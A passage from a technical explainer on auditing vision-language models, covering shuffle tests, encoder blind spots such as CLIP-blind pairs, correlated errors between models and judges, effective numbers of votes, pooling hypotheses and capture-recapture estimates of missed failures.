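*Measured or Real?* (2026) uses shuffling to check another kind of analysis, a method for comparing language models on multiple-choice questions. For each question, the researchers randomly reassigned the results among the models, so that no model was really better than another. Across four benchmarks, the method found at least one false difference in 5% to 7% of the shuffled datasets, close to the intended 5%.

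The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the usual estimate is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a classifier that used brain recordings to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people had an AUC of 0.836, against an average of 0.503 with shuffled labels. Its p-value was 0.0099, the smallest possible with 100 shuffles. Meeting the stricter threshold for testing 60 hypotheses would require at least 1,199 shuffles. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) used 5,000 shuffles for each of 64 conditions to test whether models' mistakes about colours follow the meaning of a colour word in the picture. Rerunning a whole audit thousands of times would usually be impractical, but a few dozen runs are enough to estimate how many hypotheses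 pass by chance.

### Why the false umbrella passes anyway

In the pedestrian example, the gap between 20% and 6.6% is about 3.8 standard errors, so the umbrella hypothesis passes the strict threshold for 60 tests. Testing on new photographs doesn't expose the mistake, because the captioner mistakes canes for umbrellas there too. In the shuffled audits, people with canes are no more likely to be among the errors than anyone else, so the gap usually disappears. The gap in the real audit then looks unusual by comparison, and the control seems to support the false hypothesis.

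Each control works as intended here. As with the tablecloth, the link between the word and the errors is real, and shuffling tests only whether such a link exists. The EEG paper also warns that its shuffled labels do not rule out other confounding. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar risk with human raters. If raters associate women with family life, they may report more family themes in texts by women than the texts contain.

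The engineer can find the mistake by looking at the photographs. Of the 28 missed people whose captions mention an umbrella, 24 are holding a cane, so ten of these photographs chosen at random would usually show eight or nine canes.

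## Errors the auditor shares with the model it audits

Suppose that a classifier of road signs and the captioner that audits it use the same image encoder, and that the encoder gives a left-turn arrow and a right-turn arrow exactly the same vector. Call the encoder $f$, the rest of the classifier $g$ and the rest of the captioner $h$. For the two images $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$f(x_1)=f(x_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(f(x_1))=g(f(x_2))\ \text{ and }\ h(f(x_1))=h(f(x_2)).$$

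The classifier must therefore give both signs the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them, and the captioner must describe both the same way. A better prompt wouldn't help, as in the earlier example of the foggy road.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for similar cases. CLIP's vectors can't show which differences they leave out, so the researchers compared them with vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They looked for pairs of photographs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them "CLIP-blind" pairs.

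For 150 of these pairs, they wrote questions about the visible difference, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model passed a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the vision-language models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini passed more often than guessing would.

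GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Among ten CLIP-type models tested on 15 pairs per pattern, larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's image encoder, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, and each model's scores had a correlation above 0.7 with CLIP's.

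That correlation is based on only nine points, so an observed value of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.93. Some patterns may also be hard for any model, whatever its encoder, so the result doesn't establish that the errors come from CLIP.

### Similar vectors are not identical

Two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.95 are still $\sqrt{2-2(0.95)}\approx 0.32$ apart, and later layers can amplify a small difference. CLIP's image encoder also outputs a summary vector for the whole image, which CLIP compares with texts, and hundreds of patch vectors, each representing a small square of the image. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors, but the search for CLIP-blind pairs compared only the summary vectors.

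Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested whether the image encoder's patch vectors contain information that its summary vector lacks. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same encoder and weights, on pairs of pictures such as a mug to the left of a plate and a mug to its right. CLIP matched both pictures to the right captions 1.9% of the time, and LLaVA did so 93.2% of the time. They then retrained LLaVA so that its language model received only the summary vector. This version succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version that received the patch vectors.

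LLaVA's advantage over CLIP was much smaller on the CLIP-blind pairs. LLaVA passed 36.0% of them, only 11 points above guessing, and CLIP passed 14.0%. The patches contain only some of the missing differences, or at least LLaVA can extract only some of them.

How prone an auditor is to shared errors therefore depends on which vectors it uses. B2T uses CLIP's summary vector for both its captions and its keyword scores, so if that vector doesn't encode which way an arrow points, both steps miss it. A captioner that uses the patch vectors might still describe the arrow correctly, but CLIP could then give the keyword a useless score.

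The question given with an image also affects which details the model encodes. Li, Koh and Du turned LLaVA into an embedding model that produces one vector per image. It matched 95.1% of the left-right pairs when it received a question along with the image, and none without the question. A single vector can hold the relevant detail, but the model needs some indication of which detail is relevant, and the prompt "describe this image" doesn't give a captioner that information.

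Other work also finds information in encoders that the full models don't use. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, trained linear regressors to predict a picture's rotation from an encoder's vectors. The predictions were within about 3 degrees on average, while the four vision-language models that use these encoders failed at the same task. But each regressor was trained and tested on rotations of the same picture. The result therefore shows that the vectors change when a picture is rotated, but not that the encoders represent rotation in a way that carries over to new pictures.

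*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 images for which one model's answers had barely responded to changes in the picture. Six models changed their answers on only 2% to 11% of these images after an alteration. Simple probes on the models' encoders could tell altered from unaltered images 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) examined a later stage, the language model. In 68% to 91% of the errors that three models made on POPE's yes/no questions, a middle layer ranked the right answer first but the final layer did not. Some of these cases probably occur by chance, since there are only two plausible answers and many layers.

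An auditor can share an encoder with the audited model without sharing all of its errors. If the encoder preserves a detail that the audited model later loses, a captioner may recover it by using a different language model or being asked a more specific question.

### Models from different companies fail on the same questions

Models with separate encoders can also share errors. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei et al., 2026) contains 235 questions that students considered easy and that leading models had failed in October 2025. On the 43 that asked for a written answer about an image, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 66.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%. No model got above about 57% on counting objects in an image. Other weaknesses were specific to a model family. GPT models, for example, did worse than Gemini models on questions about objects but slightly better on the rest.

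Stronger models have appeared since, and the benchmark is small, with only 21 questions on counting. The students chose questions because models failed them, so the scores don't show how often models err on ordinary images. A low average for two models also doesn't show that they fail on the same questions.

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) measured how much different models' errors overlap in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*. They gave 17,056 questions about photographs to GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and counted a model as wrong on a question only if it failed all three tries. For each pair of models, they divided the number of questions both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. This ratio, the Jaccard overlap, was between 0.32 and 0.37.

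These values are larger than they look. If two models each get $n$ questions wrong and share $s$ of them, the overlap is $J=s/(2n-s)$, so the shared part of each model's errors is

$$\frac{s}{n}=\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

If the two models have similar error rates, overlaps of 0.32 and 0.37 mean that 48% and 54% of one model's persistent errors are also errors of the other. Wrong answer keys could account for some of these shared errors, since any model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key counts as wrong.

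GPT-5 also sorted the errors into 12 types, such as counting, spatial relations and reading text. When two models failed on the same question, it assigned both failures to the same type 71% to 76% of the time. This figure may exaggerate how similar the failures are, because GPT-5 labelled both and the type can often be guessed from the question. Hou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the internal state of a fourth model, without any output from the other three. It predicted which questions each of the three would get wrong with an AUC of about 0.8, which is the strongest evidence that the errors depend on the question.

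### The arithmetic of being wrong together

Suppose that two models err with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. If their errors were independent, both would err on a share $p_1p_2$ of the inputs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, with each error coded as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the definition of correlation to write the share on which both err as

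$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With error rates of 10%, the formula gives 1% for independent errors, 3.3% for $\rho=0.26$ and 4.2% for $\rho=0.36$. In the experiments, the average correlation was 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family.

Suppose an auditor without access to labels answers the same yes/no question as the audited model on 1,000 images and reports a failure whenever their answers differ. Each model is wrong on 100 images.

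| Error correlation | Both wrong, so no report | Only the audited model wrong | Only the auditor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.26 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.36 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.36, the audit misses 42 of the 100 errors, and half of its reports are the auditor's own mistakes. Making the auditor more accurate helps more than making it moderately more independent. If its error rate fell to 5% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, both models would be wrong on the same 2.9% of the images, a smaller share than if the correlation fell to 0.26 and the error rate stayed at 10%.

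An average correlation can still hide a slice on which the models always fail together. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 images show mirrored signs and both models get all of them wrong. On the other 980, each model makes 80 errors, independently of the other. Both are then wrong on about 27 images, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.18. But because the models never disagree about a mirrored sign, the audit would count the audited model as correct on all 20.

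### Catching shared errors through contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues studied how much shared error an auditor can detect without labels. They counted an error as shared when two models accepted the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight language models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on written claims from five datasets. The experiments involved no images, so they are only indirect evidence about captioners and classifiers.

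The check pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and an auditor can detect this without knowing any arithmetic. The number of such pairs is the minimum number of errors the models share.

However, if both models accept only the claim that 61 is greater, they are wrong without contradicting themselves. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. Suppose that two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and that in 6 of those pairs they also accept the true one. The check finds the 6 contradictions and misses the 4 shared flips. More unlabelled data wouldn't reveal these flips, because swapping which claim in a pair is true turns a shared flip into a shared correct answer, with no change the auditor can observe.

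The check initially caught 71% to 98% of the errors shared by the models' written answers, largely because the models tended to say yes to everything. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%, depending on the dataset. A model trained to be consistent would rarely contradict itself, so the check would find almost none of its errors even if it made many.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With both methods set to accept the same number of claims, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of the false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent. In the formula, the product $p_1p_2$ fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation barely moved, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

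Pairing models from different families brought little benefit. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This was partly because two families had only one model each, and these less accurate than average models appeared only in cross-family pairs. Leaving them out removed the increase, but the reduction was still at most one point with either probe. Shared error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing who developed the models is a weak guide to how well a particular pair will work.

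The models' confidence can help find some of the errors that the contradiction check misses. Among the tenth of jointly accepted claims on which a probe was least certain, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. Combining the two models' signals worked no better than using the better model alone. Shared errors can therefore be detected mainly when one model is unsure of its answer, and this method misses those that the models make confidently.

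### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of questions. For models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to remove this effect.

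CAPA starts from the probabilities that two models give to each option of a multiple-choice question. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities for option $o$, the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average over all questions of $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$. This is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. With $K$ options per question, and with $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ as the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, the agreement expected by chance is

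$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1},\qquad \text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is $0.64+0.04/3\approx 65\%$. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is about 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent errors would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. Unlike the correlation $\rho$, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This suits an audit based on disagreement, which can reveal an error even when both models are wrong, provided their answers differ.

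Goel and colleagues studied models that grade other models' answers, using CAPA to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The scores rose with the similarity between judge and model, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a strong judge resembles other strong models, which are right more often. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

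An engineer who uses such a judge to choose between two classifiers or captioners may therefore pick the one whose mistakes the judge shares. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

### Why stronger models agree more

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

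On the smaller leaderboard, a pair's agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger one, agreement was 6.6 points higher for a shared company, 7.6 points higher for a shared architecture, and about 5 points higher for the same increase in accuracy. Using an auditor from another company therefore removes some of the agreement, but much of it remains if both models are strong.

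The questions could produce much of this agreement. Suppose that one of three wrong options is tempting and attracts 75% of all wrong answers, while the others attract 12.5% each. When two models with nothing else in common are both wrong, they will choose the same wrong option $0.75^2+2(0.125^2)\approx 59\%$ of the time, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found. A stronger model makes fewer careless mistakes on easy questions, so a larger share of its errors probably falls on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

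Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, two perfect models will both be marked wrong on that 2%, with the same answer each time. Such mistakes can't fully explain correlated errors, because Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between probes on a curated set of statements with hardly any wrong labels.

Models also learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests that this may be one reason, along with similar fine-tuning and architecture, why three companies' models made similar errors when forecasting events. It reports an average error correlation of 0.77 on 568 yes/no questions, but this measure tends to be high even for unrelated forecasts, because each forecaster's error is the forecast minus the same outcome, 0 or 1. If two forecasters picked probabilities completely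 at random and half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. The leaderboard results are better evidence of shared mistakes.

### Can an auditor find an error it would make itself?

With correct labels, an audit can often find an error that the auditor shares with the model. For example, a classifier and a captioner may both mistake huskies for wolves when there is snow, so the captioner writes "a wolf in the snow". The labels show that the classifier got these huskies wrong. "Snow" is common in the captions of the misclassified huskies and rare in those of the other huskies, so the audit can report it. The captioner's error about the animal does no harm, and may even help by adding the word "wolf".

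The auditor doesn't always need to see the images. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, GPT-4 named "orientation" as a weakness after reading the text of questions people had written, so it didn't have to recognise which way a dog was facing. Labels help less when the auditor has to find the feature in the image and can't. If a classifier fails on animals facing left, and the captioner's vectors don't contain the direction, the labels show which images it got wrong, but no caption explains why. Someone would have to record the direction separately.

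Without labels, the auditor must first notice that an answer is wrong, which is hardest on questions it can't answer itself. In *MMErroR* (2026), models had to name the type of error in a flawed line of reasoning, and were then given the original questions to answer. Each model did much better on the questions where it had diagnosed the error correctly than on the rest.

Running the same model again reveals only some of these errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether six models could follow paths in an image and then list eight colours in the right order. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave identical wrong lists 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, although a great many wrong lists were possible.

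An auditor can find more errors by checking whether answers about two images contradict each other. It could ask which way an arrow points, then flip the photograph horizontally and ask again. If the encoder gives both versions the same vector, the audited model and the auditor must each give the same answer twice, and one of those two answers must be wrong. This check always catches the case from the beginning of this section, provided someone thinks of flipping the image. It can't catch the error if both models consistently call left "right".

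Asking a question in a different form can also expose an error, as can asking directly about a caption's claims. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests the same visible detail with yes/no, multiple-choice and short-answer questions and a request for a description. If a model describes a detail correctly but gets the yes/no question wrong, the auditor can detect the conflict without a label. The right answer to the benchmark's yes/no questions is always "no", so a general tendency to say yes could explain many of the conflicts.

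Hou and colleagues trained a small model to add a hint to each question. It writes the hint from the image and question alone, and the hint points to the relevant evidence without giving the answer. These hints raised the accuracy of the three models by 3.8 to 7.7 points on held-out questions from the same benchmark, so some of the models' errors were not due to fixed limits on what they could see. An auditor could compare answers with and without a hint and review those that change. However, training the hint writer required labelled examples, and hints sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones.

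When both models are wrong in every format and never contradict themselves, only an outside measurement can expose the error. DINOv2 provided that measurement in the search for CLIP-blind pairs. An auditor could look for pairs of images that CLIP and the audited model represent similarly but DINOv2 separates, and have a person inspect them. Most of the differences would be irrelevant to the classifier's task, and DINOv2 has weaknesses too. In the experiments on camera and file traces, encoders trained on images alone, as DINOv2 was, generally retained the least information about compression. An auditor could read that information from the file instead.

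A human reviewer may also share the models' mistakes. Spiro found that people's forecasting errors before ChatGPT's release resembled the models' errors across five topics, with a correlation of 0.87, and suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five topics are too few to be sure. But when an engineer can get a measurement that doesn't depend on interpreting the image, such as a laser reading of the distance to a pedestrian, it is a safer check than another opinion about the image.

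## What several different auditors add

Engineers who can't get such a measurement often ask several models and see whether they agree. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, agreement among nine may carry little more information than agreement between two.

### How many votes nine models are worth

Suppose that $k$ judges answer the same questions, that each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $\phi$. The variance of their average error is then $\sigma^2[1+(k-1)\phi]/k$. For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

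$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

If $\phi$ is 0, the effective number of judges is $k$, and if $\phi$ is 1, any number of judges counts as one. As $k$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\phi$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx2.2$ independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than about 2.6.

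All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. Their individual error rates were between 28% and 36%, so independent errors would have produced about 0.04 such pairs on average. The models all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51. A check for disagreement among them would have flagged the other 22.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, which makes shared errors more likely, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

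These were text questions, so the figures for captioners may differ. The effective number also describes how much averaging reduces error, rather than how many failures a group of auditors can find.

### A limit that pairwise correlation doesn't show

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied methods that choose one of several models' answers, for example by voting or by picking a model for each question. Any such method fails when every model is wrong. If that happens on a share $\beta$ of the questions, accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$.

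All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%). The best single model answered 83.6% correctly, so picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have added at most 11.2 percentage points. With only 17 such questions, the true value of $\beta$, the share that every model fails, could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but Chen shows that this average doesn't determine $\beta$ for three or more models. In the following example, two groups of three auditors (A, B and C) each look for four failures.

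| Failure | Missed in the first group by | Missed in the second group by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both groups, each auditor misses two failures and any two auditors share exactly one miss, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the first group finds all four failures, while the second finds only three.

A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the questions. Using a separate correlation for every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. The gap grew with the number of models.

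A simple explanation is that some questions defeat every model. If their share is $\pi$, and each model fails independently on the remaining questions with probability $\alpha$, then

$$\beta=\pi+(1-\pi)\,\alpha^{k}.$$

With $\pi=5\%$ and $\alpha=30\%$, two models both fail on 13.6% of the questions, and five models all fail on 5.2%. Adding more models beyond five barely lowers this rate.

Whether all models fail on the same question also depends on the answer format. Chen gave models 79 science questions in two formats. With multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly, probably because one of many models is likely to guess right. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 questions, though a panel of language models graded those answers and grading mistakes may have affected the count. The written format is more relevant to audits because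 a proposer also has to write its own hypothesis.

In an audit, $\beta$ is the share of real failures that no auditor proposes. Merging hypotheses could recover some of these failures, because the limit applies only to choosing among existing answers. If one auditor proposes wooden benches and another proposes benches on beaches, a third model could combine them into a new hypothesis to test, wooden benches on beaches.

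### Pooling hypotheses instead of voting on them

Voting is a poor way to combine proposals. Suppose three auditors each have a 40% chance of proposing a real failure, independently of one another. At least two of them propose it 35% of the time, so a majority vote finds it less often than a single auditor would. At least one proposes it 78% of the time. A majority vote helps when each voter is right more than half the time, which is reasonable to expect on a yes/no question but not when naming one feature out of thousands.

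Even on ordinary questions, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen tested 455 groups of three models. On average, the majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier set.

Pooling keeps every hypothesis the auditors raise and tests each one on data, so a correct hypothesis can help even if only one auditor raises it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared pooled reviews on 150 known errors. One review from each of two different models found 85 of the errors between them, while two reviews by the same model found 64. Over three runs, the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and the same-model pairs found 30% to 43%.

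Pooling several models' findings doesn't always help. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that models reviewing code mostly detected the same bugs, so a second model mainly added false alarms. None of the five models found anything in 19 of 150 code samples.

Suppose three auditors each propose 20 hypotheses, of which 6 are true. True hypotheses are more likely to overlap, so the combined list might contain 10 true and 42 false ones, which lowers the share of true hypotheses from 30% to 19%. An auditor who divides a 5% threshold by the number of tests now needs a gap in error rates of about 3.3 standard errors, up from 3.0. Finding four more real failures is worth this slightly stricter test.

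Even with the statistical correction, each auditor can add a false hypothesis of its own, like the umbrella in the pedestrian example, which passes every test because the model confuses two objects. The engineer therefore has to look at photographs for more hypotheses. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of models that review hardware designs, recommends combining different models, or settling their disagreements by simulation, over asking one model repeatedly. In an audit, the equivalent is to run the audited model on new photographs that fit the disputed hypothesis.

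Voting is better suited to verification, such as checking whether a photograph shows a cane. The number of auditors that propose a hypothesis can also help the engineer decide what to check first, as long as hypotheses that only one auditor proposed stay on the list.

### Using disagreement to find failures

An audit can also start from disagreement between models. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, used this approach in MultiMon, an early system for finding failures of CLIP's text encoder. If two sentences have different meanings but CLIP gives them nearly the same vector, any image generator that relies on that vector will probably draw at least one incorrectly.

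MultiMon used DistilRoBERTa, a text-only encoder, to detect the difference in meaning, much as the search for CLIP-blind photographs used DINOv2. It searched a large collection of sentences for pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.7 in DistilRoBERTa and kept the 150 with the highest similarity in CLIP, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then described the general types of failure behind these pairs, including ignoring negation, quantities or spatial relations, and wrote new pairs from each description to test whether the failure recurred.

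GPT-4 identified 14 types of failure from pairs collected from two sets of sentences. For 12 of them, CLIP again encoded the two sentences almost identically in at least half of the new pairs. Most of the information came from the disagreement between the encoders. Without the collected pairs, language models named only 2 of the 14 types, and their descriptions produced successful new pairs 29% of the time.

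Tong and colleagues also checked whether the failures affected image generators. Two of the researchers labelled the generated images without knowing which method had produced each pair of sentences. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% for a version that started from random pairs.

MultiMon can't find a difference that neither encoder captures. The 0.7 threshold also excludes many pairs that differ in meaning but that DistilRoBERTa scores as fairly similar. Tong and colleagues chose a low threshold to keep out sentences that mean the same thing, accepting more missed failures in exchange for fewer false ones.

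The choice of language model and sentence collection also mattered. GPT-4 found 14 types of failure, Claude found 11 and GPT-3.5 found 8. Numerical differences came up in only one of the two collections, and differences in time only in the other. An engineer could therefore pool results from several collections, even with the same models.

### Estimating how many failures both auditors missed

The overlap between two auditors' findings gives an estimate of what neither found. Suppose that one auditor finds 20 real failures, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's failures. If it finds half of all failures, its 15 are half of the total, so there are 30. In general, for lists of length $n_1$ and $n_2$ with $m$ failures in common,

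$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{20\times15}{10}=30.$$

The two auditors found 25 different failures, which leaves an estimated 5.

Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. Researchers at Bell Labs then applied it to software inspection, in which several people read the same document or code for defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review showing that inspections find 57% of defects on average, so a team needs a way to decide whether to inspect again.

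For two inspectors, they recommend a version by Chapman that corrects for small numbers:

$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1.$$

In the example, this gives 29.5 failures. The usual variance formula, given in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), yields a standard error of 3.4. The 95% interval therefore runs from below the 25 failures already found to about 36. So even if all the assumptions hold, anywhere from 0 to 11 failures may remain.

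The method mainly assumes that the auditors find failures independently, which is false when some failures are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy failures and 20 hard ones, and each auditor independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 18 failures, and 13 are on both lists. The estimate is $18\times18/13\approx25$, far below the true total of 40. If neither auditor can find any hard failures, the estimate is exactly 20, because the method counts only the failures that the auditors are able to find.

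Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, measured this bias on eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people had inspected each document, and the researchers applied the method to every possible pair. In the median case, a standard version that allows for differences in skill between inspectors underestimated the number of defects by 45% with two inspectors and by 34% with three. Multiplying the two-inspector estimates by a correction factor brought the median close to the true value but tripled the variance. The researchers advise using at least four inspectors and a version of the method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

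AI reviewers show a similar bias. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two different models found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common. Capture-recapture would put the total at 102, leaving 17 unfound, but there were actually 150 errors, and the models had missed 65.

False hypotheses can instead make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that researchers never catch again. Suppose that 4 of the first auditor's 20 failures and 3 of the second's 15 are false, and that none of these are on both lists. Without them, the estimate falls from 30 to $16\times12/10\approx19$. Since the auditors found 18 real failures, this leaves about 1 unfound instead of 5. An engineer should therefore test the hypotheses before counting them.

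Failure hypotheses have no exact identifiers, so the engineer also has to decide when two of them describe the same failure. If one auditor writes "forest" and the other "bamboo", treating them as different reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from its logs. In one set of simulations, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time when records had exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when Theodoro matched them by what the action did.

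If the lists contain only real, correctly matched failures, shared blind spots usually make the estimate too low. So a large estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is weak evidence that few failures remain.

### Which differences are worth paying for

Running the same model again is the simplest way to add a second auditor, but in one of Chen's experiments it added less than using a different model. Repeated answers from a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for answers from different models of similar accuracy. Under the formula for effective votes, two answers from the same model count as 1.1 votes, and two from different models count as 1.4. When each group had three answers, the group of different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate.

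Using two models from different developers adds little over using two from the same developer, consistent with the earlier results on cross-family pairs. In Kohli's study, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers, so a pair was worth 1.39 and 1.44 independent votes, respectively. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

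Adding a model trained with a different objective can reveal more failures, as it did when MultiMon paired CLIP with a text-only encoder, but the two models may still share many failures. Tong and colleagues gave 27 of their inputs to two image generators, one that used the T5 text encoder instead of CLIP and one with an undisclosed encoder. About 70% of the inputs still produced errors, though they came from the figures in the original MultiMon paper and so were probably unusually clear failures. When they ran MultiMon on T5 itself, they also found failures that CLIP did not have, such as confusion over ambiguous pronouns.

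A different type of input can help when the first type lacks a feature. In Theodoro's experiments, two logs lost records during the same outages, so their overlap was a poor guide to what both had missed. The 95% interval based on that overlap contained the true count in only 10 of 277 usable runs. When Theodoro compared the logs with a record of the system's final state, a suitable interval contained the true count in 269 of those runs. File headers could play a similar role for a classifier that fails on mildly compressed images.

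Human experts differ from an auditing model in more ways than a second model does, but they are not always better at finding failures. *PRISM* (2026) compared reviewers of scientific papers on pooled lists of flaws. One AI system found 64% of the critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. These averages don't show how many flaws only people found, which matters more when choosing a second auditor.

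Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because the same annotators' majority label defined the correct answer. Kohli also simulated each panel by drawing labels independently from the recorded answers, which ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

An expert's main advantage may be knowing something that isn't in any of the inputs. Several language models reading the same X-ray reports might all propose "portable", as in the audit described earlier, while a radiologist might suspect the frontal view.

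## Finding failure slices without captions

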